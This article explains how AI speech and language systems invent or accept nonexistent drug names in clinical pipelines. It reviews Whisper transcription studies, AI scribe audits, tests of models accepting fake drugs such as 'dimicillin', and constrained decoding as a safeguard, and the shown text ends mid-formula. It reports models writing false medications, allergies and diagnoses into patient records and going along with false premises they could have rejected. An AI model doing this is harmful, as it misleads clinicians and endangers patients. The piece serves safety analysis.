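# Catching fabricated drug names and other invented entities in safety-critical AI pipelines

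## What a fabricated name is and where it can do harm

A fabricated entity is a nonexistent thing named in an AI system's output, such as a drug, disease, diagnosis code, clinical study or software package. For example, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper put "hyperactivated antibiotics", a medicine that does not exist, into a transcript. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported the case for the Associated Press in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. They also reported that some 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to write up visits.

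A fabricated name matters most when it enters a pipeline, the series of steps that leads from an input through the model to an action, such as updating a medical record or dispensing a drug. A guardrail is a check or limit on the model's output that applies before anyone uses it.

### The Whisper study and newer speech systems

*Careless Whisper*, a June 2024 conference paper by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, measured how often Whisper wrote things that nobody had said. The audio came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that follows brain injury, often a stroke) and with a control group without it. The interviewees retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The team cut nearly 40 hours of this speech into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

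Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, while correctly transcribed speech stayed the same. The researchers therefore picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the human transcript contained. They read these segments by hand. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had added phrases or whole sentences. The true figure is probably higher, because the search would have missed inventions that were identical in both runs. Of the 312 faulty transcripts, 38% contained content the team classed as harmful: violent content, false associations such as made-up names or illnesses, or false authority such as a YouTuber's sign-off. The study did not count drug names separately, so it gives no rate for invented medicines.

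These results are for a 2023 system. When the team reran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced none on the same segments, and the team inferred that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That inference was weak, since the team had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them.

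Later work contradicts it. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) had people listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark invented words in the output of seven speech models, including Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet. Each model invented text on between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips. The team selected clips on which the models disagreed, so these rates do not reflect everyday use. Audio-language models, which answer questions about a recording, also invent speech. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received a noisy recording with no intelligible speech and returned "She asked if I had seen the movie."

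Whisper is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of the large-v3 version. In its tests, large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of 42 silent clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of non-speech sound. When the audio carries little evidence, the part of the model that generates text keeps writing likely words. A variant trained to stay quiet wrote words on only 9.3% of the non-speech clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli's own retrained version wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, but it still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

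OpenAI has moved from Whisper to newer models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*, the company reported 89% fewer hallucinations (text with no basis in the input) for a December 2025 model than for whisper-1, the Whisper version it sells as an online service. OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide lists 26 February 2027 as the shutdown date for whisper-1, though this does not affect copies of Whisper that people have already downloaded. Users of the replacement, gpt-transcribe, can supply a list of expected words. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) suggests including medication names, but advises users to test for "keyword hallucination", where a listed word appears in the transcript although nobody said it. A list meant to get drug names right can therefore add a real drug that nobody mentioned.

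A speech system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it gets drug names right. In a ranking reported in The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*, the best system gets 2.3% of words wrong, but that measure counts an error in a drug name the same as an error in "and". Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER* that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another.

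### Four faults in a name

Few clinicians work from a raw transcript. An AI scribe records or receives the consultation and drafts the clinical note, which adds a second place where names can go wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. Several of their cases help to separate four faults that people often lump together:

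- A fabricated entity does not exist. "Hyperactivated antibiotics" belongs here.
- A misspelling points to a drug that exists and that the source did mention, but gets the letters wrong, as when a note has "metfornin" for the diabetes drug metformin (an example made up for illustration).
- A wrong real entity exists but stands where another belongs. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the scribe's medication list had nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug.
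- A real entity that the source never mentioned replaces nothing. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

The simplest guardrail is an existence test, which looks up each drug name from the output in a registry, a maintained list that people treat as the authority on which drugs exist. This test can catch a fabricated entity, and it also catches the misspelling "metfornin" because no drug has that name. But a misspelling can also produce the name of another real drug. Dropping two letters from "prednisolone" gives "prednisone", a different steroid that is in the registry. Nifedipine and Gemzar also pass because both are real drugs. Catching a real but wrong name requires comparing the note with the conversation it came from.

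The fabricated name "hyperactivated antibiotics" combines an odd adjective with an ordinary word for a class of drugs. Software that looks up each word separately may accept "antibiotics" and treat "hyperactivated" as a description. An earlier step has to identify which words make up the name before a lookup can work.

Some errors fit none of the four faults. One scribe recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two issued prescriptions, and another halved a paracetamol dose. Every name in those entries was correct, so a check on names alone would miss them.

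It is hard to say how common the four faults are, because the available counts group them with other errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure of some kind in 31.3% of notes, and the largest group concerned allergies and medication lists. That figure depends heavily on the standard of proof. The AI reviewers that verified the errors confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors when told to be strict and 79.0% of the same sample when told to be lenient. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in notes written by a language model and found that 1.47% had no support in the transcript. The doctors judged 44% of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The serious ones were most common in the plan, the part of a note where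 new prescriptions go. The study's largest category, "fabricated", covers unsupported content in general, so it would include a real drug that nobody mentioned as well as an invented one.

There is less evidence from live use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback from clinicians in a large US hospital system. Drug errors, including misspelled names, wrong doses and made-up details, accounted for 72 comments, or 18.5% of those about safety. But clinicians left written feedback on fewer than 1% of 50,123 visits, and a doctor who corrects a name has no need to report it. The comments therefore show that drug names go wrong in practice, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

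### From the prescription to the patient

AHRQ's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from a US government health research agency, divides medication use into four steps: a clinician orders the drug, someone transcribes the order, a pharmacist dispenses the drug, and a nurse, carer or patient administers it. A mistake at any step counts as a medication error, even if someone catches it before it reaches the patient. In 1995 figures collected in *Percent of medication errors occurring within the four stages*, 39–49% of errors occurred at ordering, 11–12% at transcription, 11–14% at dispensing and 26–38% at administration. These figures predate both electronic records and AI, so they describe errors in work done entirely by people.

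AI now writes drug names at the prescribing step. In February 2026 Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, released a tool that listens to the visit, drafts the note and suggests orders. An Epic executive told Healthcare Dive that clinicians must review the orders before placing them. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Oracle's competing product drafts prescriptions from the conversation. With both products, a drug name can go from speech to a draft order without anyone typing it.

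Utah has gone further and allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to process renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. Under the agreement, described in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system may not start a new drug or handle controlled substances. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians working for Doctronic agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has started its own review. Limiting the system to renewals also gives it less opportunity to invent a drug name, because the correct one is already on the patient's record.

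At the transcribing step, AI reads names that people have written. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tests small models that extract drug names from images of prescriptions. It labels an output "unsafe" if it includes none of the drugs on the prescription, so a reading with one correct drug and one invented drug would not count as unsafe. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related use of a language model at Amazon Pharmacy. The system extracts details such as dose and frequency from a prescription and assembles them into directions for the patient.

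Pharmacists have traditionally caught other people's mistakes at dispensing. AI is now used at this step too, and *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* examines language models that help pharmacists review prescriptions. At administration, the nurse or patient mostly acts on a name already settled in earlier steps.

A drug that does not exist should not reach the patient by this path, since no pharmacy stocks it. The harm then comes from delay, or from someone guessing which real drug was meant. A real but wrong drug can be dispensed, and a false entry in an allergy or medication list can influence treatment without anyone dispensing the drug. In a case from Fox and colleagues, a patient with chest pain answered the allergy question inaudibly, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during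 a heart attack.

### Downstream checks and their two error rates

A downstream check acts on the model's output and leaves the model unchanged, whereas Zolkepli's retraining changes the model so that it produces fewer inventions. A hospital that buys a scribe usually cannot retrain it and may not know when the model changes. Fox and colleagues tested three products and got no version number from any of them. A lookup or comparison at the output works whichever model is running.

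Catching a fabricated name requires a source to check it against. Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so nobody could compare a transcript with the recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

A check's miss rate is the share of faulty names it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct names it flags. Suppose a batch of notes contains 1,000 drug names, of which 980 are correct and 20 are faulty. Of the faulty names, 5 are fabricated and 15 are real drug names in the wrong place. A registry lookup flags all 5 fabricated names, but it also flags 49 correct ones, perhaps because the registry lacks some brand names.

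- The miss rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%.

If only fabricated names count as faults, the miss rate is zero. Both figures are right because they count different faults, so a miss rate means little without knowing which faults it covers. Only 5 of the lookup's 54 flags were justified, so a user who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong about 91% of the time. When faulty names are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is low.

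Real detectors can miss many fabrications and also raise many false alarms. The best one that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper's output missed 41.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and 46% of its flags were wrong. The test covered invented text of any kind in difficult clips, so these rates do not carry over to drug names in routine notes.

### A ranking of preventive measures

Hospitals had to choose between kinds of safeguard long before language models existed. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that collects reports of drug errors, ranks safeguards by how much they depend on people being careful. The 2026 version of the ranking, in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, sorts ten kinds of safeguard into three levels.

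| Level | Kinds of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Forcing functions; barriers and fail-safes; automation | A feeding syringe that does not fit an intravenous line |
| Medium | Standard protocols; redundancies; warnings and checklists | A warning when a dose exceeds the usual limit |
| Low | Rules; training; available information; appeals to be careful | A reminder to read the label |

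A forcing function makes the wrong action impossible, or blocks the next step until some condition is met. It can be physical, like the syringe, or part of the software. For example, an ordering system can block any change to the route of the cancer drug vincristine. ISMP recommends combining measures from several levels and regards training as necessary but never sufficient.

If the ranking holds for fabricated names, a vocabulary constraint, which lets a person or model enter only names from a fixed list, should work better than a registry lookup that just displays a warning. The warning should work better than telling clinicians to read the draft carefully. The review that Epic and Nabla require of clinicians would then be a weak defence on its own, since it depends on a busy reader's attention.

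The ranking is best treated as a hypothesis. ISMP bases it on human factors engineering, the study of how people interact with equipment and procedures, and the article cites no trial comparing the levels. A US National Academies committee reviewed the error-reduction strategies of ten organisations and found that most of the proposed measures were based on expert opinion.

Experts also rank the same measure differently. In an independent double check, a second person verifies an item without first seeing the first person's result. ISMP lists it as a redundancy, at the medium level, but its examples of low-level rules include requiring two pharmacy workers to independently check children's medicines. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* puts double checks among the weaker actions and software enhancements among the intermediate ones,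 whereas ISMP rates automation and computerisation as high. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) notes that an earlier ISMP list placed checklists and double checks fourth of seven, and adds that evidence for double-checking is very limited.

The ranking is also hard to apply to names because it grades how firmly a measure acts but doesn't account for which faults the measure can detect. For example, an ordering system that refuses every name outside the drug registry is a forcing function, which is at the top of the scale, but it would still accept nifedipine in place of ibuprofen because both are registered.

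## Why invented names sound right and how often models produce or accept them

Convincing fake drug names are easy to build because real ones follow a pattern. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives active substances international nonproprietary names (INNs), which, unlike brand names, anyone may use. Substances that act in similar ways share part of their names, called a stem. Ampicillin and amoxicillin, both antibiotics of the penicillin family, end in "-cillin". The shared stem lets a doctor or pharmacist recognise the group a substance belongs to, as WHO's *Health products policy and standards* explains. WHO has published more than 8,000 INNs.

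The spelling follows rules too. WHO's *The use of stems* (2004) advises against the letters "h" and "k" and recommends "f" over "ph", "t" over "th" and "i" over "y", so that a name works in many languages. "Dimicillin" follows all of these rules and ends in a genuine stem, so software that checked only a name's form would accept it, even though no such drug exists.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and favours tokens that tended to follow similar text in its training data. In that data, names ending in "-cillin" mostly appear near infections and doses, so the ending alone makes a passage about infections likely, whether or not the drug exists. The reverse plausibly happens too, with "-cillin" being a likely way to finish a word in a sentence that calls for an antibiotic. Not every invented name is this convincing. Whisper's "hyperactivated antibiotics"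 would puzzle a pharmacist at once, whereas "dimicillin" could pass for a drug the pharmacist had not come across yet.

### Producing a name and accepting one

A model produces a fabricated name when it writes one that its input did not contain. It accepts a fabricated name when it treats one in its input as real. People often quote production figures as if they described acceptance, or the reverse, but a production rate is a share of everything the model writes, while an acceptance rate is a share of the fake names it is given.

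An AI scribe can both produce and accept an invented name. The speech recogniser produces a drug name that nobody said, and the model that drafts the note lists it under medications. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the recogniser invents 10 of every 10,000 drug names and the note-writing model accepts 60% of those. Six invented names then reach the notes, or 0.06% of all drug names. The 60% applies only to invented names, so reading it as the share of drug names in the notes that are invented would overstate that share by a factor of 1,000.

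Most published figures are acceptance rates, because acceptance is much easier to measure than production. A researcher makes up a few hundred names, gives them to a model and counts the answers that treat them as real. Measuring production means searching a large amount of ordinary output for invented names, which may be rare.

### Fake drugs with real endings

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how convincing a familiar ending can make an invented drug name. They call the class marker, such as "-cillin", the "affix" and the rest of the name the "stem". WHO uses "stem" for the class marker, so "root" is a safer word for the rest.

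The team started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes, which gives an example drug and a class definition for each, and dropped two irregular cases. For each of the remaining 653 they used three names:

- a real drug, such as ampicillin
- a fake drug with an invented root and the real affix, such as dimicillin
- a nonsense word with the same invented root and an invented ending, such as dimiglimto

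The researchers matched the invented roots to the real ones in length and searched Google to confirm that no drug had the fake name. Because the fake drug and the nonsense word share a root, any difference in how a model treats them comes from the ending.

The ten models tested included Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, several open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and three models with extra medical training: MedGemma, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3. In a multiple-choice task, each model had to identify the drug from four options: the definition that fits the affix, two definitions from unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In an open-ended task, each model had to assess whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a particular condition. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then classified whether the answer treated the drug as real, and its classifications matched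 human labels on 92.3% of 300 answers.

In both tasks, the models accepted fake drugs more readily than nonsense words. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models responded more strongly to the affix than the 7-billion-parameter models did. This makes sense because an affix can mislead a model only if the model has learned what the affix means.

For three of the open models, the published breakdown is detailed enough to work out overall rates on the open task:

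| Model | Real drugs treated as real | Fake drugs treated as real |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3 7B | 86% | 71% |

None of the three models would be a good test of whether a drug exists. If a pipeline relied on Qwen to check drug names, the miss rate would be 36% and the false alarm rate 26%. Meditron3 is the same Qwen model with further medical training, which raised acceptance of real drugs by 12 percentage points and of fake ones by 35. Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1 often accepted even the nonsense words as medicines. A hospital that picks a medical model to reduce invented drugs could therefore end up with more of them.

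Models also described fake drugs when the prompt had no clinical question, only "What is" followed by the name, and they accepted names made from everyday objects, such as "tablecillin". Asking a model to reason before answering made it more cautious, but also made it reject slightly more real drugs. Mo and colleagues are inconsistent about how reliably each affix produces the effect. They tried ten invented roots with each affix on two models, and they report in the main text that few affixes worked every time but in the appendix that stable results were widespread. In both places, they report that the strongest effects often came from affixes for cancer drugs that block a particular protein, such as PARP or EGFR inhibitors.

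Answers that accepted a fake drug often didn't warn the reader by expressing doubt. In the open task, Gemini 3 Flash expressed some uncertainty in 1.8% of such answers, OLMo in 27.1% and Meditron3 in 33.6%. Two annotators, one with medical training, traced the claims in 70 answers that treated a fake drug as real. In 79% of the answers, at least some of the claims were about an existing drug, often because the model had presented the fake name as another name for that drug. A reader who looked up one of those claims might find it in a reliable source and conclude that the fake drug exists.

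### The affix score

A correct answer about a real drug can also come from its ending alone. To separate the two cases, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name and recorded how much probability the model gave to the right definition (or, in the open task, to the answer "Yes"):

- F, for the full real name
- A, for the real affix with an invented root
- R, for the real root with an invented affix
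- N, for a name with both parts invented

The affix score is the part of the full name's effect that the affix achieves by itself:

affix score = (A − N) / (F − N)

The score for the root has the same form, (R − N) / (F − N). The team's holistic score, (F − A − R + N) / (F − N), measures the remaining effect, which appears only when both real parts occur together. The three scores add up to 1. The team averaged each score over ten sets of invented parts.

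Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.90 for the full name, 0.70 for the affix alone, 0.15 for the root alone and 0.10 for neither. The affix score is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.75. The root scores about 0.06 and the combination about 0.19. This model would define the drug correctly mostly because of the affix, and it would do nearly as well with an invented name with the same affix.

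The team called a drug affix-dependent if the affix score was the highest of the three by at least 0.1. On the multiple-choice task, 120 of the 653 real drugs were affix-dependent for OLMo and 206 for Qwen. The holistic score led for 115 drugs for OLMo and 157 for Qwen. For most of the others (384 for OLMo, 250 for Qwen), the real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1 over a completely invented one. On the open task, the affix-dependent group shrank to 80 drugs for OLMo and 110 for Qwen, while the holistic group grew to 172 and 187. An ending is often enough to name a drug's class, but judging a treatment takes more knowledge of the particular drug.

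A model is more likely to guess from a drug name's ending when the drug is rare in its training text. The team counted how often each drug name occurred in OLMo's public training text. Holistic scores rose with frequency and affix scores on the multiple-choice task fell as it increased, though all of these correlations were weak (between 0.17 and 0.21 in magnitude).

This guessing also causes errors about drugs that exist. Seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, had an affix score of 1.43 in OLMo. A score above 1 means that fake names with the same ending raised the probability more than the real name did. When asked whether seliciclib treats lung cancer, OLMo described targets and trials that belong to other drugs ending in "-ciclib". It made the same kind of mistake with antazoline, describing the mechanism of naphazoline instead. Checking whether the names exist would not catch these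 errors, because both drugs are real.

Asking the model to justify its answer does little to reveal that it guessed from the affix. When the team gave three models 70 fake versions of affix-dependent drugs and asked for an explanation, Qwen chose the definition that fits the affix 41 times but mentioned the affix in only 8 of those answers. Meditron3 chose it 42 times and mentioned the affix twice. OLMo mentioned the affix more often, in 12 of 26 such answers.

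### Where the effect arises in the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers where the affix matters. They ran a model on a name with both parts invented, then replaced the activation at one layer and one token with the one from a run on a name with the real affix. If the model's answer moved towards treating the drug as real, the activation at that layer and token carried information about the affix.

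They did this for 168 cases on OLMo and repeated the analysis on Qwen. The effect was large at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. This suggests that the model first attaches a drug class to the name and later uses that class to choose an answer. Patching in the real root had a much weaker effect. Training snapshots of OLMo showed that it learned to use affixes before it learned about particular drugs.

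The team then searched OLMo's 32 layers for a single direction in the activations that controls the effect. Pushing the activations along that direction at layer 8 changed 84% of the answers that had strongly favoured the class definition to "non-existent drug". Pushing the opposite way changed 76% of confident rejections to acceptances. A random direction and a direction from layer 23 both had almost no effect. A developer could perhaps use this steering to make a model more sceptical, but Mo and colleagues tested it on one small model, and stronger steering might also make the model reject real drugs.

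### Acceptance without a familiar ending

Models can accept a name as a drug even if it lacks a pharmaceutical ending. Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, studied whether language models can pick out fabricated medications, and found that models mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs. Pokémon names do not come from WHO's stems, so appearing in a medication list probably makes them more believable. This matters in practice because a scribe's invented drugs would also appear in medication lists.

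The largest comparison of models comes from microbiology, where names also follow a pattern: a Latin genus followed by a species. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 species names, 50 in each of four groups:

- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field"
- invented Latin, such as "Solispira lumina"
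- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum"
- an invented genus with a real species, such as "Temporibacter coli"

They asked 57 models to rate their own knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, and to answer "NA" if the species was not real. Any other rating counted as acceptance. The models accepted a fake species in 33.6% of 11,399 answers, but rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 accepted 2.5% and Grok 4 accepted 4%. The overall figure is a poor guide to any particular product because it depends on which models the team chose, and it would have been lower with fewer small ones.

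When the same team asked about real species, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as other models. GPT-5 nano had the best result with fake names, but some of that success may come from a general tendency to answer "NA", which lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate.

Prompt wording mattered most for a weak model. Münch and colleagues tried three prompts of increasing length on Llama 3 8B. The shortest did not explicitly tell the model to answer "NA" for unreal species, and it accepted 98% of the fakes. A longer prompt with that instruction lowered the rate only to 97.5%. The longest also defined each level of knowledge in concrete terms, such as the number of scientific articles on the species, and the rate fell to 74%. The larger models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, accepted 1.5% or less of the fakes with all three prompts.

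### One invented term in a patient's case

Clinical requests rarely offer "does not exist" as an answer, as the tests on microbes and the multiple-choice drug questions did. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test without that option. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York wrote fictional patient cases, each with one fabricated disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading language models without pointing out the false term. According to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025), the 300 queries included invented terms such as "Casper-Lew Syndrome" and a blood test called "serum neurostatin". The six models accepted the false term in 50% to 82% of cases. One described Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

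In a second round, the researchers added a one-line caution to the prompt, instructing the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. The overall rate fell to around 45%. In GPT-4o, the best of the six models, it fell from around 50% to less than 25%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o improved by more than that, but the group as a whole probably improved by less, because its average started between 50% and 82% and so fell by at most 45% in relative terms. The caution is easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out. But GPT-4o still accepted up to one invented term in four, so a pipeline that relied on the caution alone would let many through.

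A model may also accept a false premise that it has the knowledge to reject. *When helpfulness backfires* found that models complied with illogical requests about real drugs even when they had the information needed to see the flaw. This helps explain why models can rarely accept an invented name when asked directly whether it is real, but often accept it when asked for help with a patient. Asking a model to check each name in a separate request may therefore catch inventions that it would repeat while writing a note.

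*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* summarises a benchmark from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which models endorsed fabricated medical information more readily when it appeared in the formal prose of a hospital discharge note. AI-written notes use the same kind of prose, so a model that summarises one may be more inclined to accept a drug that another model invented. Models can also pick up an invented name from published text, as happened with bixonimania, the fictitious disease described in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

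### How often models invent names unprompted

There is much less evidence on how often models produce invented names. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which tested models on China's licensing exam for pharmacists, reports that several made up drug names, doses or side effects when a question was obscure or detailed. This confirms that models invent drug names even when the prompt contains no fake name. The study does not give a rate, and exam questions about obscure drugs are probably harder than a routine consultation.

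The count by Asgari and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how often models invent drug names in clinical notes. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences and found fabricated content in 82 of them, or 0.63%. The rate for nonexistent drugs is presumably far lower, since most of those 82 sentences would involve real drugs or no drug at all.

In the same data, the rate of invented content depended strongly on how the system was set up. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 combinations of prompt and workflow, each on 25 consultations. When the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, it produced 54 unsupported sentences, more than a quarter of the 191 in the whole study. A version that wrote the note directly produced 9. The extra step made the notes worse here, even though it looks like a safeguard. A vendor could shift the rate of invented content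 as much by changing its prompt as by changing its model.

These figures suggest that invented drug names are rare in routine notes and more common when a model has to recall something obscure, but they are too limited to give a reliable rate. Researchers know more about invented software packages because a program can look up every package name in generated code, while a doctor has to review clinical notes.

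### Newer models

All of these tests used models older than the leading ones of late 2026. Mo and colleagues tested models up to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, Münch and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the best model in the Mount Sinai test was GPT-4o. The high acceptance rates of small or old models are not reliable estimates for current ones.

It is less clear how much models have improved. GPT-5 rejected nearly all the fake species, and the benchmark from *The Lancet Digital Health* found that larger models tended to endorse less false information, with exceptions. But larger models also responded more strongly to drug affixes, and Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever hedged when it accepted a fake drug. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) also reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases where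 the researchers had left out the medical image. These errors were unsupported diagnoses, not invented names, so they show only that newer models still make up missing information.

Better models will probably reject "tablecillin" and Pokémon characters, but greater capability won't solve the problem of names like "dimicillin". WHO keeps naming new substances, and in February it updated its list of stems with *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026). A new drug in an established class gets a familiar stem and an unfamiliar beginning, just like a good fake. A model whose training ended before the drug was named can work out the class of both, but it cannot tell from the names which one exists. Without a current list of drugs to check, it must either accept unfamiliar names, including fakes, or flag them, including new medicines.

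## Allowing only names from a fixed list

Checking a list of real drugs would show whether "dimicillin" exists. A registry lookup does this after the text is written, while a vocabulary constraint allows only listed names during writing. Hospitals have long used vocabulary constraints by having doctors order drugs from menus. The equivalent for language models is constrained decoding, which at each step of generation blocks every token that could not lead to a permitted output.

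### How constrained decoding works

Suppose the list holds three drugs: ampicillin, dicloxacillin (another antibiotic of the penicillin family) and dicyclomine, which relieves gut spasms. The software splits each name into tokens and stores the names as a prefix tree, in which names that begin the same way share a path until they differ. With a made-up split into tokens, the tree has three paths:

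- "amp" → "icillin"
- "di" → "clo" → "xacillin"
- "di" → "cy" → "clomine"

When the model reaches a place where a drug name belongs, four steps repeat until a path ends:

1. The model gives every token it knows a probability of coming next.
2. The software finds the tokens that continue a path in the tree from the current position.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is called masking.
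4. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token from the result.

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to lists of 4.6 to 5.9 million entries, so a list of several thousand drugs should not be too large. The paper also replaced the tree with an alphabetical list, using binary search to check whether each of the model's most likely next tokens continues an entry. This ran up to 8.5 times faster than the tree, mainly because the work can stay on the same chip as the model.

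### A real drug in place of an invented one

Suppose the model is about to write "dimicillin". It has written "di" and gives the next token these made-up probabilities: 0.90 for "mi", 0.06 for "clo", 0.01 for "cy" and 0.03 for everything else. The tree allows only "clo" and "cy" after "di", so the mask removes all other tokens, including "mi". Dividing the two remaining probabilities by their total, 0.07, gives 86% for "clo" and 14% for "cy". Each leads to a single name, so the output will be dicloxacillin 86% of the time and dicyclomine 14%.

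Both of these drugs exist, so a registry lookup that would have caught "dimicillin" lets either through. This is forced substitution, in which the constraint replaces a fabricated entity with a real but wrong one. The miss rate for fabricated names drops to zero, but the number of incorrect names stays the same.

Substitution can also correct a name. If the doctor said "metformin" and the model was about to write "metfornin", the mask would probably lead it to the right drug. The constraint therefore helps when the intended name is on the list and close to what the model was writing, but not when the model has made up a name from nothing, because there is then no intended name to recover.

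A designer can add "no match" to the permitted answers, but its position in the tree matters. If "no match" is available only at the start, the model must choose it before writing "di", because no path leads back. The designer could instead allow it after every token, so the model can abandon a half-written name. Suppose the model gives "no match" a probability of 0.01 after "di". The permitted total is then 0.08, and the output is dicloxacillin 75% of the time, dicyclomine 12.5% and "no match" 12.5%. Most of the errors are still hidden, because a model that strongly favours an invented name gives little probability to abandoning it. Telling the model about the option may not be enough either, as the instruction to answer "NA" barely helped Llama 3 8B in the microbiology test.

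A firmer rule would use the total probability left after the mask. In the example without an exit, that total is 0.07, so 93% of the model's probability was on text that the list forbids. The software could return "no match" whenever the total falls below some limit, such as 0.5, and keep the model's original wording beside it for a person to read. It would then always flag "Dimicillin". The rule would also cause false alarms, for example when the model starts to write a correct brand name and the list has only generic names, so a developer would have to test where to set the limit.

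### How masking distorts the choice

Masking can pick an unlikely name even when a better one is on the list, because at each step it checks only whether a permitted name is still reachable, not how likely the model is to generate that name.

Suppose a name can begin with one of two openings, A or B. Without the mask, the model starts with A 90% of the time, but only 1% of the names it would then write are on the list. It starts with B the other 10% of the time, and 90% of those names are on the list. The mask blocks neither opening, because each leads to at least one permitted name, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time.

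The alternative is to let the model write freely and keep only the valid results. In 1,000 attempts, 900 would start with A, of which 9 would be valid, and 100 would start with B, of which 90 would be valid. B would make up about 91% of the valid results, which matches the model's own probabilities among permitted names, whereas masking picks A 90% of the time.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that sells soccer gloves and used soccer shoes but no new soccer shoes. When asked for a product related to soccer shoes, the model starts with "soccer" 60% of the time. The mask then blocks "shoes" and forces "gloves", although the model gave "soccer gloves" a probability of only 6% and "used soccer shoes" more than 32%.

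The size of the distortion depends on how much of the model's unconstrained output would fall outside the list. If that share is *p*, Ye and colleagues prove that some combination of model and list produces a gap of at least the order of

ln(1 / (1 − *p*))

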